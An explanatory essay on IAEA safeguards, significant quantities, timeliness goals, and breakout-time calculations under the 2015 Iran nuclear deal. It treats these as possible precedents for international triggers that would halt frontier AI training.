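# Nuclear breakout time and enrichment limits as precedents for halting AI training on early signs

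## How nuclear safeguards act before a weapon exists

Nuclear safeguards are the inspections, measurements and records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on to check that states use nuclear material only as they have promised. The IAEA counts uranium and plutonium, and it raises an alarm when some goes missing or a state stops inspectors from counting it, without waiting for a bomb to be built. Several proposals would apply the same logic to artificial intelligence. They raise the question of whether an international agreement should halt the training of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on signs that appear before a dangerous system exists.

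A precursor is a material, activity or ability that a dangerous end product needs and that an observer can see before the product exists. Enriched uranium is the standard nuclear example. A trigger is a condition that the parties write into an agreement in advance and that sets off a stated response, such as a halt, once someone finds that it holds. The nuclear system measures precursors well, in kilograms and days, but its triggers are much looser because governments must vote before any response.

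The legal foundation is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) summarises its terms. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The treaty also recognises a right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A state may therefore lawfully own the precursor to a weapon, provided that it never takes the remaining steps and lets inspectors check. Supplier governments also control exports. The Zangger Committee, a group of NPT parties, lists materials and purpose-built equipment whose export requires safeguards, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group also covers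 goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

### Fissile material and what the enrichment levels mean

Fissile material consists of atoms that even slow neutrons can split. The most important kinds are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The need for this material limits how fast a state can build a weapon, because no usable stock occurs in nature. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, nearly all the rest is uranium-238, and plutonium occurs only in traces. A state has to produce its own fissile material in specialised plants, with equipment that suppliers control, and production takes months or years. It can do the remaining engineering and testing at the same time, in ordinary buildings where outsiders have trouble seeing the work.

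The American programme of 1945 spent far longer producing uranium than turning the last of it into bomb parts, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* by the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005). The enrichment works at Oak Ridge sent the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb to the Los Alamos laboratory in batches over about a year. Engineers had assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts before Oak Ridge produced the last of the uranium. Cochran estimates that Los Alamos then needed at most nine days to finish the final uranium components.

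A bottleneck helps inspectors only if they can see it. Gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium in modern plants, need far less space and electricity than the older diffusion plants. Cochran argues that a state could build a small centrifuge plant with little risk that inspectors or foreign intelligence services would notice. In the mid-1990s, inspectors began to collect and analyse dust particles from surfaces inside enrichment plants. This made secret production at a declared plant much riskier, but inspectors can sample only the places they can enter.

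Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Five levels recur in the diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme. For a starting batch of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, the last column below shows how many atoms remain at each level if a plant keeps all 7 and discards only uranium-238.

| Share of uranium-235 | What the level means | Atoms remaining |
|---|---|---|
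| 0.7% | Natural uranium, as it comes out of the ground | 1,000 |
| 3.67% | Within the usual range for power-reactor fuel; the ceiling in the 2015 Iran deal | about 190 |
| 20% | The IAEA's line between low and high enriched uranium; fuel for some research reactors | 35 |
| 60% | Far above what any ordinary power reactor needs; the highest level Iran has declared making | about 12 |
| 90% | The usual figure for weapons-grade uranium | about 8 |

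Uranium enriched to 20% is much closer to weapons-grade than the percentage makes it seem. To turn natural uranium into weapons-grade uranium, a plant must remove about 992 of every 1,000 atoms. It has already removed about 809 of them at 3.67% enrichment and 965 at 20%, and the step from 60% to 90% removes only about 4. Real plants also discard some uranium-235, which makes the true proportions less lopsided, but the general point still holds.

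The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as direct-use material, which a state could use in a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. Plutonium is also direct-use material, except for mixtures so rich in plutonium-238 that the IAEA exempts them. Natural and low enriched uranium are indirect-use material because they need more processing first.

### From a treaty phrase to kilograms and days

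The working rules for safeguards under the NPT come from a 1972 model agreement that the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 28 gives the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities to weapons or "purposes unknown", and the deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection. Diversion means putting material to a use that the agreement forbids. The objective includes no figures for how many kilograms are significant or how many days count as timely.

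The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) had to supply the numbers. An IAEA bulletin of the period describes its members as external consultants who helped the secretariat formulate criteria for evaluating inspection reports. Cochran writes that SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and identified four quantities that needed values: the amount of material that matters, the time within which inspectors should notice its loss, the probability that they notice it, and the probability of a false alarm. SAGSI submitted its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977.

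A significant quantity is roughly how much nuclear material a state must hold before the chance that it could make a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", in the words of the IAEA glossary. Conversion time is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state needs to turn material in a given form into the metal components of a weapon. The timeliness goal is the Agency's target for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion of each class of material. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 glossary. The timeliness goals come from the previous edition (IAEA, 2002) because the new edition's section on safeguards concepts no longer lists them.

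| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg plutonium; 25 kg uranium-235; 8 kg uranium-233 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
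| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

For enriched uranium, the unit measures only the uranium-235. About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contains 25 kg of uranium-235, and about two tonnes enriched to 3.67% contains 75 kg. The timeliness goals apply to states where the IAEA has not yet concluded that undeclared material and activities are absent. The IAEA draws that conclusion using the wider access it gets under a supplementary agreement, the additional protocol, and inspectors may then work to longer deadlines.

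The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded", rather than the amount from which a state is known to be able to build one or the amount that physics requires. Its glossary warns readers not to confuse significant quantities with critical masses, and the values allow for material that a state would lose in conversion and manufacture. A state holding 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched form has reached the threshold even if its engineers are incompetent, because nobody outside can rule out that they are good enough. Uncertainty about the state's skill never raises the threshold. Because this precaution is built into the unit, inspectors can apply it without arguing for it each time.

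When it estimates conversion times, the IAEA similarly assumes that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts. Few states would meet all these conditions. Under the Safeguards Criteria, the inspection rules it drew up between 1988 and 1995, the Agency goes further and presumes that it cannot rule out any state's ability to convert material, whatever else it knows about that state. Since then the IAEA has moved towards plans tailored to each state, based on six factors such as the state's technical capabilities, the type of agreement in force and the record of cooperation. The factors do not include intention, and when the Agency maps the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, it does not judge whether the state means to take one.

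SAGSI's remaining two numbers are the probabilities of detection and of a false alarm. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA uses a detection probability of 90% where it wants high assurance from material accounting and 20% where low assurance is enough. It usually keeps the probability of a false alarm to 5% or less. Even at 5%, twenty checks at plants where no material was missing would produce one false alarm on average, and someone would have to investigate it. Any system that looks for early signs will have false alarms to investigate. The IAEA chose its false alarm rate in advance and planned its inspections around it.

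### Cochran's objections and the reply that these are planning figures

Cochran, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the numbers don't serve their purpose. He argues that the values for plutonium and high enriched uranium are technically indefensible and should be cut by a factor of about eight. If he is right, the values don't fit the definition, because the possibility of a nuclear explosive could not be excluded for much smaller amounts either, and the margin of caution would be smaller than it looks. He points out that lower values would also shorten some of the conversion times, since a state would have less material to process.

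Cochran accepts seven to ten days as a reasonable estimate for turning metal into weapon components, given what Los Alamos managed in 1945. But the timeliness goal for the same metal is a month, at least three times as long, so an inspector could meet the goal in full and still arrive weeks after the state had finished. A month is also far too short for diplomacy. Cochran doubts that it would even cover the paperwork, in which IAEA staff report to the Agency's governing board and the board reports to the United Nations Security Council. He adds that inspections in practice came less often than the goals required, because the Agency was short of money and member states resisted.

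Cochran's own account includes a defence of the numbers. SAGSI offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. Inspectors need some figure to decide how often to visit a plant and how many containers to measure, and a uniform one avoids a dispute with each government. Under the 2001 glossary, detection time need only correspond approximately to conversion time. On this view, nobody promised that inspectors would always arrive before a bomb was made.

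The reply fully answers the charge that the IAEA is breaking a commitment. It leaves unresolved the technical dispute between the Natural Resources Defense Council's estimates of the quantities and the values the IAEA printed in both 2001 and 2022. It is weakest against the complaint about time, because what the planners called the number does not affect whether a warning arrives early enough to use. It has also become harder to check the IAEA's performance against its own figures. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017), a Washington think tank, noted that internal guidelines still required minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, but the IAEA's yearly safeguards report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them.

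Cochran concludes that if no inspection schedule can give useful warning for a material, states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of it or own enrichment plants. This would restrict the precursor itself rather than only monitor it. Governments have not adopted his general ban, but the 2015 deal with Iran applied a milder version to one country by capping its stock of enriched uranium and its level of enrichment.

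### How the Agency reaches a finding

Inspectors start from discrepancies, which are inconsistencies in a plant's records or between the records and what they observe on site. A discrepancy does not by itself put a state in breach, but one of at least one significant quantity counts as a possible anomaly. So does a refusal to admit inspectors, a seal that shows signs of tampering, or an important change to a plant that the operator did not report. Many of these have innocent explanations, and the secretariat resolves them itself.

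When doubts remain, the Director General takes them to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and generally meets five times a year, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024), a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. These states consider their alliances when they vote.

Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the Board may act once it concludes that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to nuclear weapons. The Board therefore need not establish that a diversion took place. John Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the wording to negotiators who doubted that inspectors could ever prove one. Inspectors are unlikely to find a nuclear weapon and much more likely to find hints. The phrase "purposes unknown"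 in the statement of the objective also means the Agency does not have to show where the missing material went.

Carlson would hold the Board to the usual standard of international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities, so the evidence must make diversion more likely than not. This is stricter than the literal text, under which an inability to verify is sufficient, and Carlson himself complains that "diversion" and "non-compliance" have no agreed definitions. The text does require the Board to give the accused state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. According to Carlson, if a state has failed to declare material, the starting presumption is that the failure may be part of a diversion, and the state has to show otherwise. An undeclared enrichment plant would make that presumption very hard to rebut. If a state refuses to cooperate at all, the refusal is itself a serious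 breach, and the Board can find non-compliance without deciding whether any material was diverted.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board must call on the state to correct its non-compliance without delay, and must report the non-compliance to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the IAEA supplied. The IAEA may also suspend the state's membership rights, but the Board cannot take that step alone. Under a separate article, the IAEA must notify the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence.

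These penalties are modest. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA acknowledged that formal collective sanctions had not been very effective and that the reactions of individual governments would matter more. It also noted that states are very reluctant to specify in advance which sanctions they would impose if a treaty were breached. The nuclear precedent is therefore an incomplete model for a trigger, because it has a written condition that governments can find to be met but no agreed response beyond reporting and some loss of privileges.

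The Board has considerable discretion in finding a state non-compliant. Carlson lists six states that the IAEA had reported for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material or activities, and the Board took up their cases in the mid-2000s. It considered the breaches very serious but found neither state non-compliant. Carlson's explanation is that weak regulators and poor training made diversion an unlikely reading of the facts. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, asked in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) whether the Board had in fact found the two states non-compliant and, if so, why it had not reported them to the Security Council. He wanted the Board to set the record straight and treat future cases consistently.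 Carlson's explanation is plausible for each case taken alone, but a government reading the rules beforehand could not have predicted the result.

The procedure is also slow. The Board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council five months later, in February 2006, according to MyJoyOnline. The second time, almost fifteen months passed between the finding and the referral. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, and in June 2026 it adopted a further resolution calling on Tehran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, The Express Tribune (2026) reports. The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, and Tehran rejected the decision as political and unlawful, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions,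 and Al-Monitor (2026) lists Russia, China and Niger as the states opposed.

### Fitting detection, finding and response into the time left

A warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. James Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, writes as a retired official who helped to draft the Agency's inspection criteria, and he holds that the principal goal of inspectors should be to warn the Board early enough for governments to prevent a diversion or a dash for a bomb. The requirement fits on one line:

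time to detect + time to reach a finding + time to respond < time the state still needs for a weapon

The figures in the table of materials fall short of this rule. In every row, the timeliness goal is at least as long as the upper end of the conversion time. The one-month goal exceeds upper ends of ten days and three weeks, and the three-month and one-year goals equal theirs. If a state had prepared everything in advance and inspectors detected the diversion on the last day the goal allowed, no time would remain for the Board to make a finding or for any government to respond.

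That is a worst case. The goal is an outer limit, and detection can come sooner. If inspectors visit monthly and material disappears on a random day, the next visit is about fifteen days away on average. The state also needs longer than the conversion time, which excludes transport, final assembly and later steps, and assumes preparations that many states have never made. Governments have a real chance to act in time if the material is low enriched uranium, since conversion may take most of a year and a visit may fall early in that period, but almost none if it is high enriched metal. Regular Board meetings can be three months apart, and the two Iranian referrals took five and fifteen months, counting only from the finding.

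Safeguards may do some good even where the rule fails. The IAEA describes them as a deterrent as well as a warning system, and a government that expects punishment may never start building a weapon. The threat of punishment can deter even if the punishment would come after the weapon is built. But deterrence also needs a credible response. The IAEA conceded in its booklet of the early 1980s that detection might pose no meaningful risk to a state that did not expect effective sanctions.

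Governments can stop a state from building a nuclear weapon only if they detect the attempt and respond before the state finishes. They can detect and respond sooner through more frequent inspections, continuous monitoring and a response decided in advance. They can also lengthen the time a state would need to build a weapon by limiting its nuclear material and enrichment machines. Negotiators with Iran relied mainly on such limits and measured their progress in breakout time, which is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb from its present stocks and machines.

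### The matching terms for AI

Training compute is the closest equivalent in AI to a quantity of nuclear material. It is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this total before training starts by multiplying the number of chips, their useful speed and the running time. For example, ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged ability at which a developer or regulator must act, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a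 biological weapon. Unlike training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance, capability can be tested only once a model is at least partly trained.

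## How breakout time is calculated and how the Iran deal limited it

Breakout time depends on how many centrifuges a state has, how much enrichment each does in a year, the size and enrichment level of the state's enriched uranium stockpile, and how much weapons-grade uranium it wants. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former US nuclear security official compares these inputs to sliders. More centrifuges shorten the time, and a smaller stockpile lengthens it. The American negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal had instructions to reach a breakout time of one year and hold it for a decade or more, and they could trade one input against another to do so.

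### The work needed for one bomb

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). A plant splits its uranium feed into a product richer in uranium-235 and a waste stream, called the tails, that is poorer in it. The equations below come from an MIT class note, *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001). F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each.

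F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

V is the value function, which is zero for an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238 and rises as a stream becomes purer in either. The formula gives the work done as the total value of the two streams leaving the plant minus the value of the feed. Centrifuges run in cascades, which are groups of machines connected by pipes that pass uranium from one stage to the next. In an ideal cascade, separative work is proportional to the total flow through the machines, so dividing the work by what one machine does in a year gives the number of machine-years a task needs.

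The worked example takes the IAEA's significant quantity for high enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. The plant starts from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the tails. The rest is arithmetic:

- Feed: 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = about 6,062 kg, which leaves about 6,035 kg of tails.
- Value function: 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed.
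- Separative work: 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 = about 5,360 SWU.

Iran's first-generation centrifuge is the IR-1. According to analysts cited by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, the US government put its output at 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. At 0.9, the 5,060 machines that the deal allowed to operate would do 4,554 SWU a year and need about 14 months to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. At 1.0, they would need just under 13 months.

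The concentration of uranium-235 left in the tails is also an assumption. A state with plenty of uranium and little time can leave more there. At 0.4%, the work falls to about 4,730 SWU and the time to twelve and a half months, but the plant needs eight tonnes of natural uranium instead of six.

### Why the level and the stockpile matter as much as the machines

Most of the enrichment work comes early, because the batch shrinks as the plant removes uranium-238. By the same arithmetic, a plant that has made enough 3.67% uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235 has done 59% of the work needed to enrich it to 90%. The share rises to 89% for uranium enriched to 20%, and to 97% for uranium enriched to 60%. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives a similar figure for the 20% level, about 90%.

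The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser described low enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work". In February 2015, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, quoted the phrase in a critique of the negotiations with Iran. A state can do this work lawfully and under inspection, then use it years later. Limiting centrifuges controls only how fast a state can do new work, so negotiators also had to limit how much enriched uranium Iran could keep and how far it could enrich it.

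### The limits in the 2015 deal

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the European Union. The nuclear limits are in *Annex I*, published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The limits' durations run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016.

| Subject | Limit | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 |
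| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 |
| Operating centrifuges | 5,060 IR-1s, all at the Natanz plant | 10 |
| Underground plant at Fordow | No enrichment and no nuclear material; at most 1,044 IR-1s | 15 |
| Testing advanced centrifuges with uranium | Only the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8, in small numbers, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 |
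| New centrifuge designs | Computer modelling allowed; a prototype for mechanical testing needs approval from the parties' Joint Commission | 10 |
| Uranium and plutonium metal | No production and no research on working it | 15 |

According to the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, issued in April 2015 after the Lausanne talks, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and about 10,000 kg of low enriched uranium. The deal cut the number of installed centrifuges to 6,104. Iran stored the other 13,000 or so under IAEA monitoring for spare parts and did not have to destroy them.

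The deal limited centrifuge research because more advanced machines would have let Iran enrich uranium faster without exceeding the limit on their number. The IR-2m, an advanced model of which Iran had already installed about 1,000, does roughly 3.6 SWU a year, according to David Albright and Sarah Burkhard in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020). Replacing 5,060 IR-1s with the same number of IR-2ms would have given Iran about four times the capacity. For the first eight and a half years, Iran could therefore test the most promising models, the IR-6 and IR-8, only singly and in small cascades, and after that in groups of up to 30. Welded pipes recombined the enriched and depleted streams from these cascades, so Iran's engineers could learn from the tests without producing a stock of enriched uranium. From the end of year eight, Iran could build up to 200 of each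 model a year without rotors, the parts that spin, and after year ten it could build complete machines.

The caps on enrichment level and stockpile outlast the cap on centrifuges by five years. A separate, confidential plan governed enrichment during those five years. The Associated Press obtained it in July 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) reproduces its terms. During years 11 to 13, Iran would install between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges and reach about 12,500 SWU a year. The Institute, a Washington research group to which Albright and Burkhard belong, estimated a breakout time of four months at the end of that period. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, says Iran's overall capacity would stay the same in those years. But the terms the Institute quotes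 describe capacity growing from the level of 5,060 IR-1s "at a roughly linear rate".

### How the limits added up to twelve months

The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, and making it from natural uranium takes about 940 SWU. In a breakout, using this stockpile would save Iran that much work, leaving about 4,420 of the 5,360 SWU it needs for one bomb. At 4,554 SWU a year, the permitted machines would take 11.6 months, very close to the official twelve. The table below shows the effect of relaxing one limit at a time while keeping the others. All its figures are calculated from the formula, assuming each IR-1 produces 0.9 SWU a year.

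| Case | Work left (SWU) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All limits in force | 4,420 | 11.6 months |
| 19,000 operating IR-1s instead of 5,060 | 4,420 | 3.1 months |
| 1,250 kg of gas at 3.67% instead of 300 kg | 1,460 | 3.8 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 20% instead of 3.67% | 570 | 1.5 months |

Relaxing any one of the three limits shortens the one-year breakout time by at least two thirds. The cap on enrichment level has the largest effect relative to its size, because 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 20% already contains more uranium-235 than one bomb needs.

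The White House said the deal would extend breakout time from "2 to 3 months" to at least a year, for at least ten years. It gave the shorter figure for April 2015, when an interim deal from November 2013 was already restraining Iran. The Arms Control Association gives the same two to three months for the period before the interim deal. But Albright and Burkhard cite an Institute study that put breakout time at no less than 1.0 to 1.6 months before the interim deal and 1.9 to 2.2 months under it.

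The close match between 11.6 and twelve months is partly luck. The formula assumes an ideal cascade, which wastes nothing, but Iran's cascades wasted a good deal. It also allows no time for rearranging the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium. Both omissions make the estimate too short, while the table's assumption that Iran would leave its stored centrifuges unused for a whole year makes it too long.

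A rough month-by-month model in *Coming Up Short*, a post on the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, treats these steps separately. It starts with 5,000 SWU a year of capacity and 300 kg of enriched uranium, and assumes Iran reinstalls two cascades of about 170 machines every month. By the end of the seventh month, Iran has a tonne of uranium enriched to 3.67%, enough feed for one weapon. Enriching it to 90% takes just under two more months. The author then adds time for rearranging the cascades and, admitting to some "hand-waving", estimates a total closer to a year.

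### How the assumptions move the estimate

The largest dispute was over which stored centrifuges Iran would reinstall. Albright and Burkhard's calculator gives a breakout time of 12.4 months under the deal if Iran reinstalls only IR-1s, which was the US Department of Energy's position. If Iran also reinstalls its 1,000 IR-2ms, the time falls to seven or eight months. They think this is more likely because the IR-2m was among Iran's best machines and broke less often. Later events lend their view some support, since Iran put a cascade of IR-2ms back into its pilot plant soon after it began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019.

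Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, a 2015 defence of the one-year figure, responds to the related concern that Iran could reinstall its stored IR-1s. It argues that Iran could hardly reinstall 13,000 centrifuges during a breakout, since it had installed slightly more than 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 the year after, and that inspectors would notice if it tried. This argument is persuasive for the IR-1s but does little to support the Department of Energy's assumption about the IR-2ms. Installing a thousand of those would be well within the pace Iran had already managed, and each has about the enrichment capacity of four IR-1s.

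In March 2015, Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimated a shorter breakout time than the US government did. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, he assumed that a bomb takes 5,000 SWU, that each IR-1 produces 1 SWU a year, and that Iran would run about 6,500 machines, a number from press reports of the talks. This gave nine months from natural uranium, or seven to eight if Iran kept 500 kg of enriched gas. He asked which parameters Washington was using. The final deal closed much of the gap by lowering the number of machines to 5,060 IR-1s, which would need almost twelve months from natural uranium on Heinonen's assumptions.

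Experts also disagree about how much uranium one bomb takes. Albright and Burkhard count 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, which contains about a tenth less uranium-235 than the IAEA's unit. Cochran would cut the IAEA's unit to about an eighth. That would shorten breakout time by much more than a factor of eight, because the permitted stockpile alone would then hold enough feed for a bomb. By arithmetic, 5,060 IR-1s in an ideal cascade would need about two weeks. Brookings replies that Iran would want to be certain of its first bomb and would not risk a smaller design, and that enriching more low enriched uranium would still be the slow part. The second point holds for a modest cut in the quantity but not for one as deep as Cochran's.

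Analysts who agree on the inspectors' data can still differ by a factor of two on breakout time. For June 2020, when Iran held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%, the Arms Control Association reported estimates from three to six months. It attributes the range to uncertainty about how well the advanced centrifuges worked and how enriched different parts of the stockpile were. Albright and Burkhard show how the average enrichment level changed the estimate for February of that year. If the usable stock averaged 4.5%, Iran needed about 900 kg of it and 3.1 months for a bomb. If it averaged 3.5%, Iran needed 1,250 kg, slightly more than it had, and 4.6 months, including some setup time. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) concludes that experts estimate breakout time rather than calculate it. The formula is exact, but analysts have to judge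 the centrifuges' output, their breakages and the time needed to rearrange them.

The estimates converge again when the stockpile is large and highly enriched, because little enrichment remains to be done. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that by March 2022 a State Department official put breakout time at as little as one week, and that in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged it "probably less than one week".

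Returning to the deal's limits would no longer restore a one-year breakout time. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, that the time would be shorter because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. The model in *Coming Up Short* gives four to five months if Iran can install six cascades a month of centrifuges that each do 6 SWU a year. Even a deal that left Iran with no centrifuges and no enriched uranium would give only six or seven months. The author concedes that these figures assume a ready supply of new machines, and nobody outside Iran knows what survived the damage to its factories. Because a later agreement could remove machines and uranium but not the engineers' knowledge, the research limits were the hardest part of the deal to replace once they had lapsed.

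### One bomb, no warhead and a secret plant

A state with material for only one bomb has no arsenal, because it must either use up the bomb in a test or rely on an untested design. Thielmann (2014), writing for the Arms Control Association, proposed that negotiators also consider "effective breakout", the time a state needs to build a credible nuclear arsenal. In an earlier article with Robert Wright, which FPRI cites, he used the term more narrowly to mean the time needed to produce one deliverable weapon. FPRI uses it to mean the time needed to enrich enough uranium to be reasonably sure of ending up with a usable weapon, which it puts at two or three bombs' worth at least.

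Crisis Group estimates that needing enough uranium for two bombs doubles the breakout time. For Iran under the deal, that estimate is about right if the number of centrifuges stays fixed, and the formula gives 26 months. But Albright and Burkhard point out that a state in breakout would keep adding centrifuges, so the uranium for the second bomb could take less time than the first if there was enough low enriched uranium to feed them. Effective breakout is longer than the official figure, but multiplying that figure by the number of bombs overstates the difference.

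Breakout time also leaves out weaponization, the steps from weapons-grade material to a usable, deliverable weapon. A state must turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, surround it with explosives and fit the result to a missile. Crisis Group estimated that these steps would take 6 to 18 months after enrichment is finished. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US intelligence community assumed in 2015 that Iran would need about a year for them but could do them while it was enriching. On that assumption, the total was still about one year, so breakout time was a fair guide to the time before a bomb while the deal was in force. It became a poor one as the stockpile grew, because when enrichment takes only a week, nearly all the remaining time is weaponization. A separate part of *Annex I* addresses weaponization by banning work such as computer simulation of nuclear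 explosives, with no expiry date.

The secret-plant objection is more serious because the official figure assumes that Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors could come every day. The US government long judged that Iran would be more likely to enrich in secret, which analysts call a sneak-out. Crisis Group notes that Iran built both Natanz and Fordow covertly and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies exposed them.

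How quickly a secret plant could produce enough material for a bomb depends on how enriched its starting uranium is. The former official in Defense One expects that secret sites alone would take much longer than all of Iran's declared machines and material together. Albright and Burkhard estimate about three months for a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2ms, but they assume it starts with low enriched uranium made elsewhere. If it started with natural uranium, it would take about six months according to the formula. The stockpile cap would therefore slow even a secret programme, unless Iran had also hidden enriched uranium.

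The negotiators relied mainly on inspection to guard against a secret plant. The IAEA would monitor Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and its stock of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20, so that a hidden plant would need a hidden supply of both. If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, Iran and the other parties had at most 24 days from the first request for access to settle the matter. None of these measures changes the calculated breakout time, so judging the deal by that number alone would leave them out.

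Iran could also shorten its breakout time gradually, which Heinonen calls a "creep-out". FPRI argues that a stockpile cap is especially vulnerable to this, because the state must keep giving up material that its centrifuges go on producing. It could stop and blame a broken conversion plant or a late shipment. A cap on centrifuges is harder to evade this way, because the state would have to install equipment in view of inspectors. The stockpile cap in the interim deal had already led to a dispute. Heinonen complained that no IAEA report since November 2013 had shown Iran's enriched gas below the agreed ceiling of roughly 7.5 tonnes. Brookings acknowledged that Iran had exceeded the ceiling at various times but held that it brought the stock down by each deadline.

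### The case for a worst-case figure

Albright and Burkhard describe breakout time as a realistic minimum, or credible worst case, rather than a forecast. It allows for inefficient cascades and broken machines, but not for every delay that Iran's programme had suffered. Calculating an average would require probabilities that outsiders cannot supply. They also point out that weaponization might stay hidden until a test, so the production of weapons-grade uranium is the last stage that outsiders can expect to see. A government planning a response needs to know the least time it might have. An estimate that is too short makes the government hurry unnecessarily, but one that is too long may lead it to respond after the uranium is ready.

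This is a good defence of worst-case estimates in general, but it counts against the official one, because twelve months was the minimum only if Iran left its IR-2m centrifuges in storage. Albright and Burkhard's own minimum was seven or eight months. They write that officials privately acknowledged the assumption to one of them, while advocates of the deal kept citing twelve months in public. A State Department official later told the Congressional Research Service that the measure was useful for structuring the talks and "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". Using an estimate to win votes for the deal creates pressure to make it longer, when a minimum used for planning should err towards being short.

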